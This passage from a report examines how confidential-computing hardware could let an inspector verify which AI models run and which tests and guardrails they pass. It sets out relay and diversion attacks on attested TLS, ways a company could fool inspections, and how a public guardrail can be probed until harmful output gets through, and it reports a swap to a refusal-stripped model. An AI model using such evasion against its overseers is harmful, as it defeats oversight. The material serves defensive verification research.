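All of this assumes that the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE that signed the report. Most products build the connection with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, and add attestation to it. Engineers call the combination attested TLS.

Each TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a secret even though anyone may be listening. For example, suppose both sides use the public numbers 5 and 23. The client picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5^15, which is 19. The client then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. A listener knows 5, 23, 8 and 19, but with numbers of realistic size, nobody knows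 a practical way to work out the secret numbers from these.

An attacker who can intercept messages can defeat the exchange by running a separate one with each side. If the attacker's secret number is 3, it sends both sides the remainder of 5^3, which is 10. It then shares the secret 6 with the client and the secret 5 with the server, and can read everything the client sends. Websites prevent this by signing the handshake with a key whose certificate names the site. An attested server may have no such certificate, in which case the client relies on the report alone.

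In a relay attack, the attacker forwards the client's challenge to a genuine TEE, collects the report and presents it as its own. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a connection meant for one machine to another that can pass the checks. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS, which prepares its evidence before the handshake, and on a draft IETF standard that sends evidence during the handshake.

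Muhammad Usama Sardar (TU Dresden), Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet then looked for relay attacks using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol. ProVerif assumes that the encryption is unbreakable and that the attacker can intercept, alter and replay any message. Their paper, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (2026), tests the rule that if a client accepts a report on a connection with secret x, and the server issued that report on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. In the toy attack x is 6 and y is 5, so the rule fails.

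They applied the rule at three levels. The weakest covers the shared secret. The next covers the key for the rest of the handshake, which the two sides derive from the shared secret and their opening messages. The strongest covers the key that protects the user's data and also depends on the later handshake messages. A protocol that satisfies the rule at one level also satisfies it at every weaker level.

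The researchers tested seven things that a server might put in the report to tie it to the connection. ProVerif found all seven insecure.

| What the report contains | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| The random number in the client's opening TLS message | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| A separate nonce for attestation | No listed product |
| A value calculated from the client's opening message (the early exporter) | No listed product |
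| The server's public key | No listed product |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No listed product |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's revised specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier version of the draft IETF standard |

An attacker can forward a nonce or the client's whole opening message, so including either in the report doesn't tie it to one connection. Including a public key is better, provided nobody outside the TEE has the matching private key. AMD's firmware signs the report data without interpreting it, so a valid report doesn't show how the software generated the key or who else holds it.

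Meta's original design contained no public key, so an attacker only had to pass the random number to a real machine and return its report. Trail of Bits missed this in its audit. Miladinovic and colleagues, whose own product was also vulnerable, note that the audit used no formal methods.

### How serious is it?

The public catalogue of software flaws lists the Cocos AI problem as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors, and an attacker must first obtain the temporary private key. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists no complete workaround, only measures that reduce the risk, such as keeping the firmware up to date.

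The best reason not to be alarmed about relay attacks is that they require a private key. Someone who can read a key out of a TEE can probably read the customer's data there too, and so has little need for a relay. But keys can be exposed in other ways. A company might install the key from outside when the machine starts, or a bug might leak it. Sardar and colleagues also point to a 2025 flaw in which some AMD Zen 5 processors reported success while returning numbers that were not random enough. They do not claim that this exposed any product's keys, but such a flaw could let an attacker guess a key. An attacker could also take a key from a badly guarded server and use it to impersonate the well-guarded one that the customer meant to use.

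Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because the flaw they describe scored 7.5 for severity while several attacks on the hardware scored between 2.5 and 5.9. The scores don't support this comparison, because some harmful attacks, such as the TEE.fail attack on memory hardware, have no score.

### Replies and repairs

Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the finding and concede that their protocol's security depends entirely on the private key staying inside the TEE, though they add that breaking into a TEE's memory is difficult. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more flaws, each scoring 9.1. One let a client on the AMD path accept a report whose report data field was empty and which was therefore not tied to any key or nonce.

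The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable project in July, and the draft IETF standard was withdrawn the next day. Privasys, another supplier, moved to a different design in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues wrote that Contrast and Meta's service were still vulnerable.

Steve Van Lare, a vice president at the security company Anjuna, objected to headlines that called confidential computing broken. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), he says the flaw arises because the server sends its evidence before the key that protects the user's data exists. He recommends checking each TEE first, then giving it a shared secret and building the connection from that secret, as Anjuna's own product does. An impostor without the secret could not join the connection. However, the secret has to be delivered to the TEE, so the scheme still needs a key that never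 leaves the TEE. An attacker could also run identical software on their own genuine machine, pass the check, and receive the secret.

The IETF set up a working group called SEAT to write a standard. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires fresh evidence tied to each connection and calls for formal analysis while the engineers write the specification. It also forbids changes to existing TLS messages, which seems to exclude the repair that Sardar's team first proposed, because that repair alters the message the server uses to sign the handshake. Even if allowed, the repair would reach only the middle of the three levels.

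Sardar now favours attestation after the handshake. In Usama and Tiru's (2026) design (Usama is Sardar's middle name), the client and server first complete an ordinary TLS handshake. The client then requests evidence over the encrypted connection, and the server replies with a report and a proof tied to that connection. The client can request new evidence at any time, which matters for an inspector who wants evidence all year. The drawback is that the connection opens before the check is finished, so the application has to withhold its secrets until the check is complete.

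Supporters of attestation during the handshake replied in March 2026 that their newer draft mixes in random material from both sides. Sardar and colleagues answer that it still includes no shared secret and so cannot stop a relay. Sardar is the main analyst of this dispute but also a party to it, because he is promoting a competing draft. At the March meeting, 7 people said they had read the newer draft and 19 said they had not, according to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* minutes. By October the group had adopted neither design, only a document on use cases.

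*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes how to protect existing programs without rewriting them. The attestation report contains a hash of the number that the server sends in the handshake, 19 in the toy example. If an attacker substitutes 10, the client hashes the number it received and finds that the result doesn't match the report. An attacker who passes on 19 unchanged cannot calculate the shared secret. The method depends on software inside the protected machine to attest only numbers that belong to its own live connections.

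### Whose chip is it?

Even if one of these repairs works perfectly, the company can give the inspector a secure connection to the wrong machine without stealing a key or breaking any encryption. Suppose she asks for a report from the server in rack 14, which is training a forbidden model, and the company routes her challenge to a server in another building. That server is genuine and runs the approved software, so its report passes every check, and her connection ends inside the TEE that signed it.

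Commercial customers have a version of the same problem. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) describes how Contrast accepted any valid report with the expected firmware and measurements, whichever machine had produced it. An attacker who could intercept the traffic, and who could forge reports or extract secrets on a single machine they held, could impersonate a protected service elsewhere. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged reports on Intel TDX with a small device that an attacker can fit to the memory in minutes.

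*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a test for whether a report comes from the machine that received the challenge. Two protected programs on the same machine derive the same secret key from the hardware. One encrypts the nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. Decryption fails if the attacker has forwarded the request to a different machine. But the test still passes if the company sends the inspector's entire connection to the other building, because both programs are there.

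She needs a link between a chip's identity and a known owner or place. Processors can supply the identity. Cocos AI's policy file has a field for AMD's chip number, and Intel's certificates contain a platform number. The hard part, which members of the SEAT group have raised, is how a relying party learns which numbers are legitimate.

### Registers of chip identities

The simplest answer is for the owner to publish a list of its machines. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research company, Google publishes a register of its confidential hosts. A customer can look up the platform number from an Intel report to see whether it belongs to Google. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly has an organisation vouch for its own machines, and argues that this also deals with diversion. It assumes that stealing keys requires physical access, in which case a diverted connection could reach only machines in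 the organisation's care. Sardar and colleagues dispute this assumption and say that attacks can succeed without physical access.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a stronger link called Data Center Execution Assurance. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip that records how the server started and signs the record. The design ties the confidential virtual machine's report to evidence from that module, so the customer has one root of trust from the processor's maker and another from the data centre's operator. This prevents an attacker from combining valid evidence from different machines. Intel has announced a lighter scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes as a response to physical attacks.

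The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, is trying to avoid dependence on a single owner. Its *Proof of Cloud Website* describes a signed register of server identities with several levels of checking. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* explains that members tie a chip's number to one physical machine at one location, and that several independent members must approve the entry. zkVerify (2025) reports that an early round of checks used random challenges, live verification of Intel reports, and shared hashes of the results so that members could compare them. A sixth machine was due to follow within weeks. By comparison, the inspector's site has 10,000 accelerators, or 1,250 servers if each holds eight.

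| Remedy | What it adds | Whom the verifier must trust besides the chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| Tying the report to the connection | Messages reach the TEE that signed the report | Whoever wrote the software inside the TEE |
| PRA-TLS | The report comes from the machine that received the challenge | Whoever wrote the two protected programs |
| Google's register | The chip belongs to Google | Google |
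| TEE Anchor | The machine belongs to a named organisation | That organisation |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The protected machine runs on an identified operator's host | The operator and the maker of the security module |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several companies have checked the machine and its location | The members who approved the entry |
| A register the inspector compiles on site | She has connected each number to a machine she has seen | Her own staff, and whatever stops the company from moving or altering the machine later |

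Most of these registers were designed for customers who trust the data centre and fear an impostor. A certificate that a server belongs to the company is almost no use to the inspector, because she suspects the company itself. She would do better to visit the site, connect directly to each server, send it a nonce and record the chip number in the reply. If the company later tried to answer for all 1,250 servers with 50 genuine ones, she would see the same chip numbers repeatedly. Her register would go out of date whenever a technician replaced a failed processor, so the agreement would need a repair procedure that has someone from her side present when a new number is added.

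## Running large models inside protected hardware

An inspector's encrypted channel to a confidential virtual machine ends at the server's main processor, the CPU, but the approved model runs mostly on accelerators and needs several at once. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on NVIDIA's B200, so the weights alone would need six of those chips.

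A CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't cover the GPUs that run large models. It protects the CPU and the memory assigned to it, and anything that leaves that memory passes through equipment the operator controls. This is rarely a problem with disks and network cards, which only store or carry data, because the protected program can encrypt the data first. But a GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs an unencrypted copy in its own memory.

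### The GPU's identity and report

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, were the first with built-in protection. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the protection works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together the H100's design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. The GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It then combines this key with measurements of the firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports.

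The program that checks the report can run inside the confidential virtual machine. It follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the copy in the driver. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or settings, and the program compares these hashes with approved values that NVIDIA publishes.

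None of those hashes identifies the AI model. The GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and correctly set up, while the CPU's report identifies the software that loads the model and sends the GPU its work. The inspector needs both reports. She can rely on a measured program in the virtual machine to check the GPU and refuse to use it if the check fails, or she can have both reports checked together, as NVIDIA's attestation service does. Either way, anyone who can forge the CPU's report can make a genuine GPU report worthless, because the inspector no longer knows what software is instructing the GPU.

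### The link to the CPU

When the GPU starts, the GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret through a key exchange like the one in TLS, then derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU collects the data from there and decrypts it. Both sides count the messages, so an old message fails the check if an attacker resends it.

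A firewall also blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by trying to read all 4.2 million register positions. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94 per cent with protection off to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 positions, with protection on. NVIDIA has not published what all of these remaining positions are for.

The researchers found gaps in the encrypted link as well. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the labels and queue positions readable. A hostile host could follow the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The route that matters most to the inspector is the one that carries model weights and users' data. The researchers could not determine whether it is secure, because NVIDIA keeps the software for it closed.

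### From one chip to a rack

At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one H100 GPU. NVIDIA later added a mode for eight, but Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) state in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that it does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Someone who could tap NVLink might read or change the data. Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs.

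The newest generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do this. TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. Because NVIDIA also makes the rack's CPUs, a verifier doesn't have to trust Intel or AMD as well, but a mistake by NVIDIA could now undermine both the CPU and GPU reports.

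| Hardware | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, at first | 1 GPU | None |
| H100, eight-GPU mode | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted |

The inspector's site would therefore consist of 1,250 protected servers or 139 protected racks, each with its own evidence. Work that spans several of them is harder to protect. Asad and Grunseid report that protected mode on the B200 blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so the data have to go through the CPUs at both ends, over the slow encrypted link. A new standard called TDISP would let the GPU and the network card join the protected virtual machine directly, but the hardware and drivers for it were not yet available on their system in June 2026.

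### Built-in protection or a bridge

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare accelerators like these with a second design, for accelerators that have no protection of their own.

With built-in protection, the accelerator isolates its memory, decrypts what it receives, encrypts what it sends out, turns off debugging and signs reports. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can get the key, so the CPU passes on data it cannot read and needs no TEE. NVIDIA's GPUs work only alongside a protected CPU, which decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU, so a flaw in either chip can expose everything. The guide does not cover the links between accelerators, although a large model depends on them.

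In the second design, a TEE on the CPU takes sole control of an ordinary accelerator. The hardware or hypervisor may allow only the TEE to reach the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine may serve as the TEE, with the accelerator attached to it. This design works with chips that lack confidential computing, though they still need some way to isolate their memory and disable debugging. Its main weakness is that data travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach "is not airtight".

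The inspector's main concern is that the company could change data on its way from the CPU to the accelerator. The CPU might measure the approved weights and send them out, and a device on the connection could then replace them with others. If the accelerator signs no report, she cannot even tell whether it is the chip the company says it is. She has less reason than a cloud customer to worry about the operator reading the data with a probe, since the company already has the weights.

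### What protection costs in speed

Two sets of tests on Blackwell hardware each compared a server with protection on and off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* covers one large model on a B300 server. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, tested several models on up to eight B200s. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and batch size is the number of simultaneous requests.

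| Study | Model and hardware | Workload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server | 4 to 256 requests, 1,024 tokens in and out | 2.0 to 7.5% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server | 4 to 256 requests, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0 to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), eight B200s | 32 requests, 2,048 tokens out | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, four B200s | 32 requests, 2,048 tokens out | 1.5% |
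| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, eight B200s | 32 requests, 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard software | 64 requests | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, one B200, modified software | 1 to 32 requests | 0.6% at most |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Only two of its 14 results are that good, but the average loss is still small, at 3.9 per cent, and roughly agrees with what Asad and Grunseid found on well-configured servers.

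Much of the time lost to protection is spent giving the GPU its instructions, while the model's calculations run at nearly full speed. In one test, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B on a single B200 with eight requests at a time, and protection reduced output from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179. Each step produces eight tokens, one per request, so protection lengthened a step from 4.51 milliseconds to 6.79, an increase of 2.28. The time needed to hand the GPU one piece of work rose from 3.45 microseconds to 15.7, an increase of 12.25. The software handed over about 185 pieces of work per step, which adds 2.27 milliseconds and accounts for almost all of the increase.

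In a simplified test program, recording the sequence of instructions once and submitting it as a single piece of work reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The 38.9 per cent loss has another cause. Normally the server copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. In protected mode the standard software made the GPU wait for the copy, so the GPU was busy only 57 per cent of the time, down from 74. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which nearly eliminated the loss. A company using the standard software could easily conclude that protected mode is unaffordable.

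Encrypting NVLink made direct copies between GPUs 11 to 18 per cent slower, and software cannot remove this slowdown. GPUs that share a model exchange the most data while they process the user's prompt. A long answer spreads that delay over more tokens, so the performance loss was 14.4 per cent for short answers but only about 3 per cent for long ones.

During training, the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. Asad and Grunseid put the overhead at 10 to 13 per cent for eight GPUs, but that range excludes their worst result, in which each step took 24 per cent longer when they trained a model of 41 billion weights with 8-bit numbers. Neither study measured work spread over more than one server, so the overhead of protecting a training run on thousands of accelerators is unknown.

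### Tying weights to approved machines

To let a customer run its model without getting a usable copy, a developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only after attestation, as the hospital did with its records. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), an OPAQUE executive says the standard "protects the model from the customer".

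The developer first signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. A key broker then checks the machine against them, much as the hospital's key service did, but the conditions can require evidence from the GPU as well as the CPU. If the machine meets them, the broker encrypts the key to the model's weights so that only that launch of the software can decrypt it. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

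OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. Pogorelec points out that passing these tests confirms the logic of the code, and that a developer would have to test the hardware separately. The broker also cannot distinguish a chip's signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's key.

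Like any key release, the standard cannot stop a company from using an unencrypted copy it has kept. For very dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to keep such copies from surviving. The developer could train the model on hardened servers and destroy the unencrypted weights afterwards, or train it inside a TEE and encrypt the weights before they leave. With the first option, the inspector could never be sure that the company had destroyed every copy. Training inside a TEE would give her better evidence, but the model would have to be trained there from the start, so it is too late to do this for the approved models at her site.

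### The company's choice

The company now has to decide whether to run its 10,000 accelerators in protected mode. If they are Blackwell chips, if its customers mostly want long answers and if its engineers modify the software, it would lose 3 per cent of its capacity, equivalent to 300 accelerators. The loss could be equivalent to 1,440 accelerators with short answers, and about 3,900 with standard software. NVIDIA also switches off detailed performance counters in this mode because they could leak information about the work. The engineers would lose data they use to tune the system, and the inspector would lose data that might have helped her tell training from answering questions.

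The decision is harder if the accelerators are H100s, because a single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model, and the eight-GPU mode leaves NVLink open to the company's own technicians. The company would have to replace the chips or let the inspector guard the machines.

The company could also leave protection off and run at full speed. The inspector would then want some other proof of which model is running, and the most obvious is to examine the weights, which the company has refused to allow. Giving up 300 accelerators is probably better than that. The company may want to save money by protecting only the 9,000 accelerators that it says are answering customers. The inspector should refuse, because this would leave a tenth of the site unchecked.

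## Certifying an AI system's tests and safeguards

The agreement lets the company run approved models only with certain safeguards on. Recognising the approved weights is therefore only half of the inspector's job, because she also needs evidence of how the models behave. An attestation report has room for some. Its report data field holds a value that the software chooses, which in an attested channel is usually a hash of a key and a nonce. A testing program can instead fill the field with a hash that covers a model, a test and a score:

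`report data = H(model || test || score)`

The measurement in the same report identifies the testing program. Suppose the inspector has read that program's source code and knows that it fills in the field only after running the whole test on the model. She can then be sure from the chip's signature that the score came from that model and test. The chip does nothing new, so any claim about AI depends on what the program does.

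### Testing a model without seeing it

Testing an AI system usually requires the company to give the inspector its model weights or the inspector to give the company her questions. The company loses much of its commercial value if it hands over the weights, and it can train the model to do well on exactly those questions if it sees them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that keeps both the weights and the questions secret.

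It involves a model provider, an auditor who writes the test, a regulator who approves it and the users who rely on the result. At the site with 10,000 accelerators, the inspector would be the auditor, the company would be both model provider and operator, and the two governments would have to approve the test together.

A TEE starts from published software, creates a key pair and puts the public key in an attestation report. The company and the auditor each check the report. The company then encrypts its weights so that only this TEE can decrypt them, and the auditor does the same with the test program and the questions. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the model and the test program from tampering with the rest of the TEE. The TEE then hashes the model and the test, obtains a signed report that ties both hashes to the score, publishes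 the score and this report in a transparency log, and shuts down.

Since the company cannot read the test program, it may worry that the program will leak the model's weights. The design lets the program output only one overall result. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 32 billion bits, while a four-digit score carries about 13 bits. The weights are safe from the auditor as long as the published software limits the result to a few digits.

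The auditor takes a bigger risk than the company. Her questions pass through a machine in the company's building, and if the company managed to read the memory of the trusted execution environment (TEE), it could train its next model on those questions without her knowledge.

### Results and costs of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that Amazon offers in its cloud. They used the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight so it would fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarising documents) and ToxicChat (messages that may draw a toxic answer). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

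| | TEE, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summary (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

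The TEE made little difference to the scores, but it cost 48 times as much as the GPU and was 110 times slower. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, is for the ordinary four-core processor, not the TEE.

Most of this overhead comes from running a language model on a processor that isn't built for it. Running the job in a TEE slowed it by only a tenth but roughly doubled the price, because the TEE needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to bring the overhead down to about five times. Asad and Grunseid later found that protected mode on Blackwell GPUs often reduced speed by only a few per cent, which suggests that this estimate was too high. Cost is probably no longer a good reason to refuse an audit of this kind.

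The need to trust Amazon is harder to remove. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which report to believe. This would give the inspector more confidence in the score, but every extra TEE receives the company's weights and the inspector's questions, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

### Keeping the score attached to the model

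On 8 November 2026 an intruder replaced a model that the AI computing company Prime Intellect was serving to customers. The replacement was a publicly available copy of the model, modified to remove its refusals, and it answered requests for just over two days. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that the copy did as well as the original on two tests of ability. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the original refused 98 out of 100 and the copy refused one. On HarmBench, another such set, refusals fell from 198 out of 240 to none.

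If an auditor had certified the original in October, the certificate would have stayed genuine, but it would have described a model nobody was using. Repeating the ability tests would not have exposed the swap either.

*Attestable Audits* also describes how to link a model's answers to its audit. Before a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts serving a model, it downloads the audit reports from the transparency log and includes them in its own attestation report. The company then loads the weights, and the TEE stops if their hash differs from the audited one. With every answer, the user receives a signed report linking the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A user who gets a harmful answer can take this report to the regulator, and the company cannot deny that its audited model produced the answer. Schnabl and colleagues imagine the operator of a self-driving car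 using such a report in court to prove which model was controlling the car.

The design deliberately leaves one loophole. If the full model is too large for the TEE that runs the test, the company may have a compressed copy tested and serve the original. Another TEE compresses the model and attests to the pair of hashes. This proves that the copy came from the original, but the two may still behave differently. In the prototype, the compressed model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower, though some other settings also differed. Toxicity varied little between versions compressed to 2, 4 and 8 bits, which gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers to 500 prompts. This is somewhat reassuring, but 500 prompts are too few to reveal a rare behaviour that appears in only one version. The inspector should insist on testing the exact weights that the company serves, with the same system prompt and filters.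 Protected GPUs now make it practical to test the full model.

She can run a simple check for a swap as crude as the one at Prime Intellect by posing as a customer and sending a few requests that the approved model nearly always refuses. If that model refuses 98 per cent of them, the chance that it would answer three picked at random is about 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million, so three answers would be strong evidence of a different model. A company could easily evade this check by removing only one kind of refusal or by recognising her account.

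### Signed statements about training and outputs

Testing a finished model reveals little about how the company made it. Developers often publish "model cards" and "datasheets" that describe a model's training data and accuracy, but readers have to take these on trust. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes Laminator, which he built with Vasisht Duddu and others. Laminator produces such descriptions inside a TEE (Intel's SGX), and the hardware signs them. The descriptions can include four kinds of statement.

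| Statement | Hashes in the signed report |
|---|---|
| The training data have a given mix of attributes, such as demographic groups | Training data, the mix |
| The model came from these data | Training data, model design, training settings, finished model |
| The model got this score | Model, test data, score |
| The model gave this answer | Model, query, answer |

A verifier can link the statements through the hashes they share. If a statement about the data mix and a statement about training contain the same hash of the training data, the verifier knows that the model was trained on data with that mix, without seeing any of the records.

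According to Asokan, the signatures added at most 2.05 per cent to the time needed to analyse a dataset and at most 0.35 per cent to training or testing. He compares this with zero-knowledge proofs, which need about 13 minutes to prove one language model's answer and about 15 minutes for each step of training. But the signatures were tested on small models that classified census records, photographs of faces or film reviews, because SGX cannot run a large language model at a useful speed.

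A successor, PAL\*M, uses Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and can handle models such as Llama 3.1. Large datasets create a new problem because they stay on a disk outside the TEE and the training program reads their records in random order. A company could let the TEE hash the approved data, then switch some records before the program reads them.

PAL\*M therefore hashes records as the program reads them, using a method whose result doesn't depend on their order. A simplified version adds up the records' hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Records with the hashes 12, 40 and 88 add up to 140, which leaves 43 in whatever order they arrive. If the company replaces the 40 with a 41, the result is 44, which doesn't match the approved data's 43. The real method combines much larger numbers in a more secure way. It lengthened the analysis of a dataset, which a company does only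 once, by 68 per cent, and training by 5.7 per cent.

Signed statements about the same data can also be hard to link because their hashes may not match. Companies usually clean and reformat data before training, which changes its hash. Hashes published earlier are also probably ordinary ones, which won't match an order-free hash of the same data. PAL\*M adds a signed statement for the cleaning, and another that an ordinary hash and an order-free hash belong to the same data.

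A statement for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) may be the most useful addition for the inspector. It identifies the model before and after fine-tuning, so the company could account for every new version of an approved model. However, the company could still train a model without producing a statement.

Software can count how many records carry a certain label, but it cannot check whether the people who applied the labels were honest. Asokan's design relies on a trusted certifier for claims that no program can check, which brings back the human judgment that the hardware was meant to replace.

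### Proving that a safeguard ran

Many AI services rely on a guardrail, a separate program that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. Users generally can't tell whether a service has one. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a way for a developer to prove that a guardrail is in place while keeping the rest of the service private. They designed it for agents, AI systems that use tools and act on someone's behalf.

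The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, and the TEE measures both when they load. The private agent loads afterwards, unmeasured, and everything it receives or sends has to pass through the wrapper. For each reply, the wrapper hashes the user's request together with the reply and gets a signed report containing that hash and the measurement. The user checks the measurement against the one calculated from the public code, and the hash against the conversation on the screen. Jin and colleagues tried 210 times to alter a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report or the text of the reply, and the checks caught every attempt.

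They measured the added time and expense by running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Replies and guardrail checks took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an ordinary server. Producing each report took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took about 0.005 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much because a Nitro Enclave keeps the whole guardrail system in memory, but the sums are small, since a full year would cost about $1,680 instead of $91.

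A proof that the guardrail ran does not show that the output is safe. Meta's Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiment, caught 54 per cent of unsafe content, so the other 46 per cent would have reached the user with a valid proof attached. A dishonest developer can also evade the guardrail deliberately. The guardrail has to be public for the proof to mean anything, so the developer can test the agent against a private copy until it finds wording that gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with false advice. They warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

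Another weak point in the experiment was that Llama Guard itself ran outside the TEE. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies that run models. The measurement covered the code that made the call, but not the model itself. If an intruder had swapped that model for one that approved everything, as the intruder at Prime Intellect did with a different model, every proof would still have been valid. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier must decide whether to trust such outside services. Where possible, an inspector would want the guardrail's own weights inside the TEE, where the hardware can measure them.

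### Running a test, passing it and being safe

A company that shows the inspector a certified test result may be claiming that it ran this test on this model, that the model passed, or that the model is safe. People very easily mistake one of these claims for the next.

Attestation is good evidence that the company ran the test, if the hardware is sound and somebody competent has read the testing program.

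An attested result supports the claim that a model passed only if everyone agrees on what counts as passing. In the Cambridge prototype, the same compressed model gave toxic answers to 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 per cent of prompts in three different set-ups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model generates text. A limit of 2.2 per cent would have failed the model once and passed it twice. A company could exploit this by repeating a test until it got a good result, but in *Attestable Audits* the auditor supplies the questions for each run and so can count the runs. The agreement should fix the number of runs beforehand.

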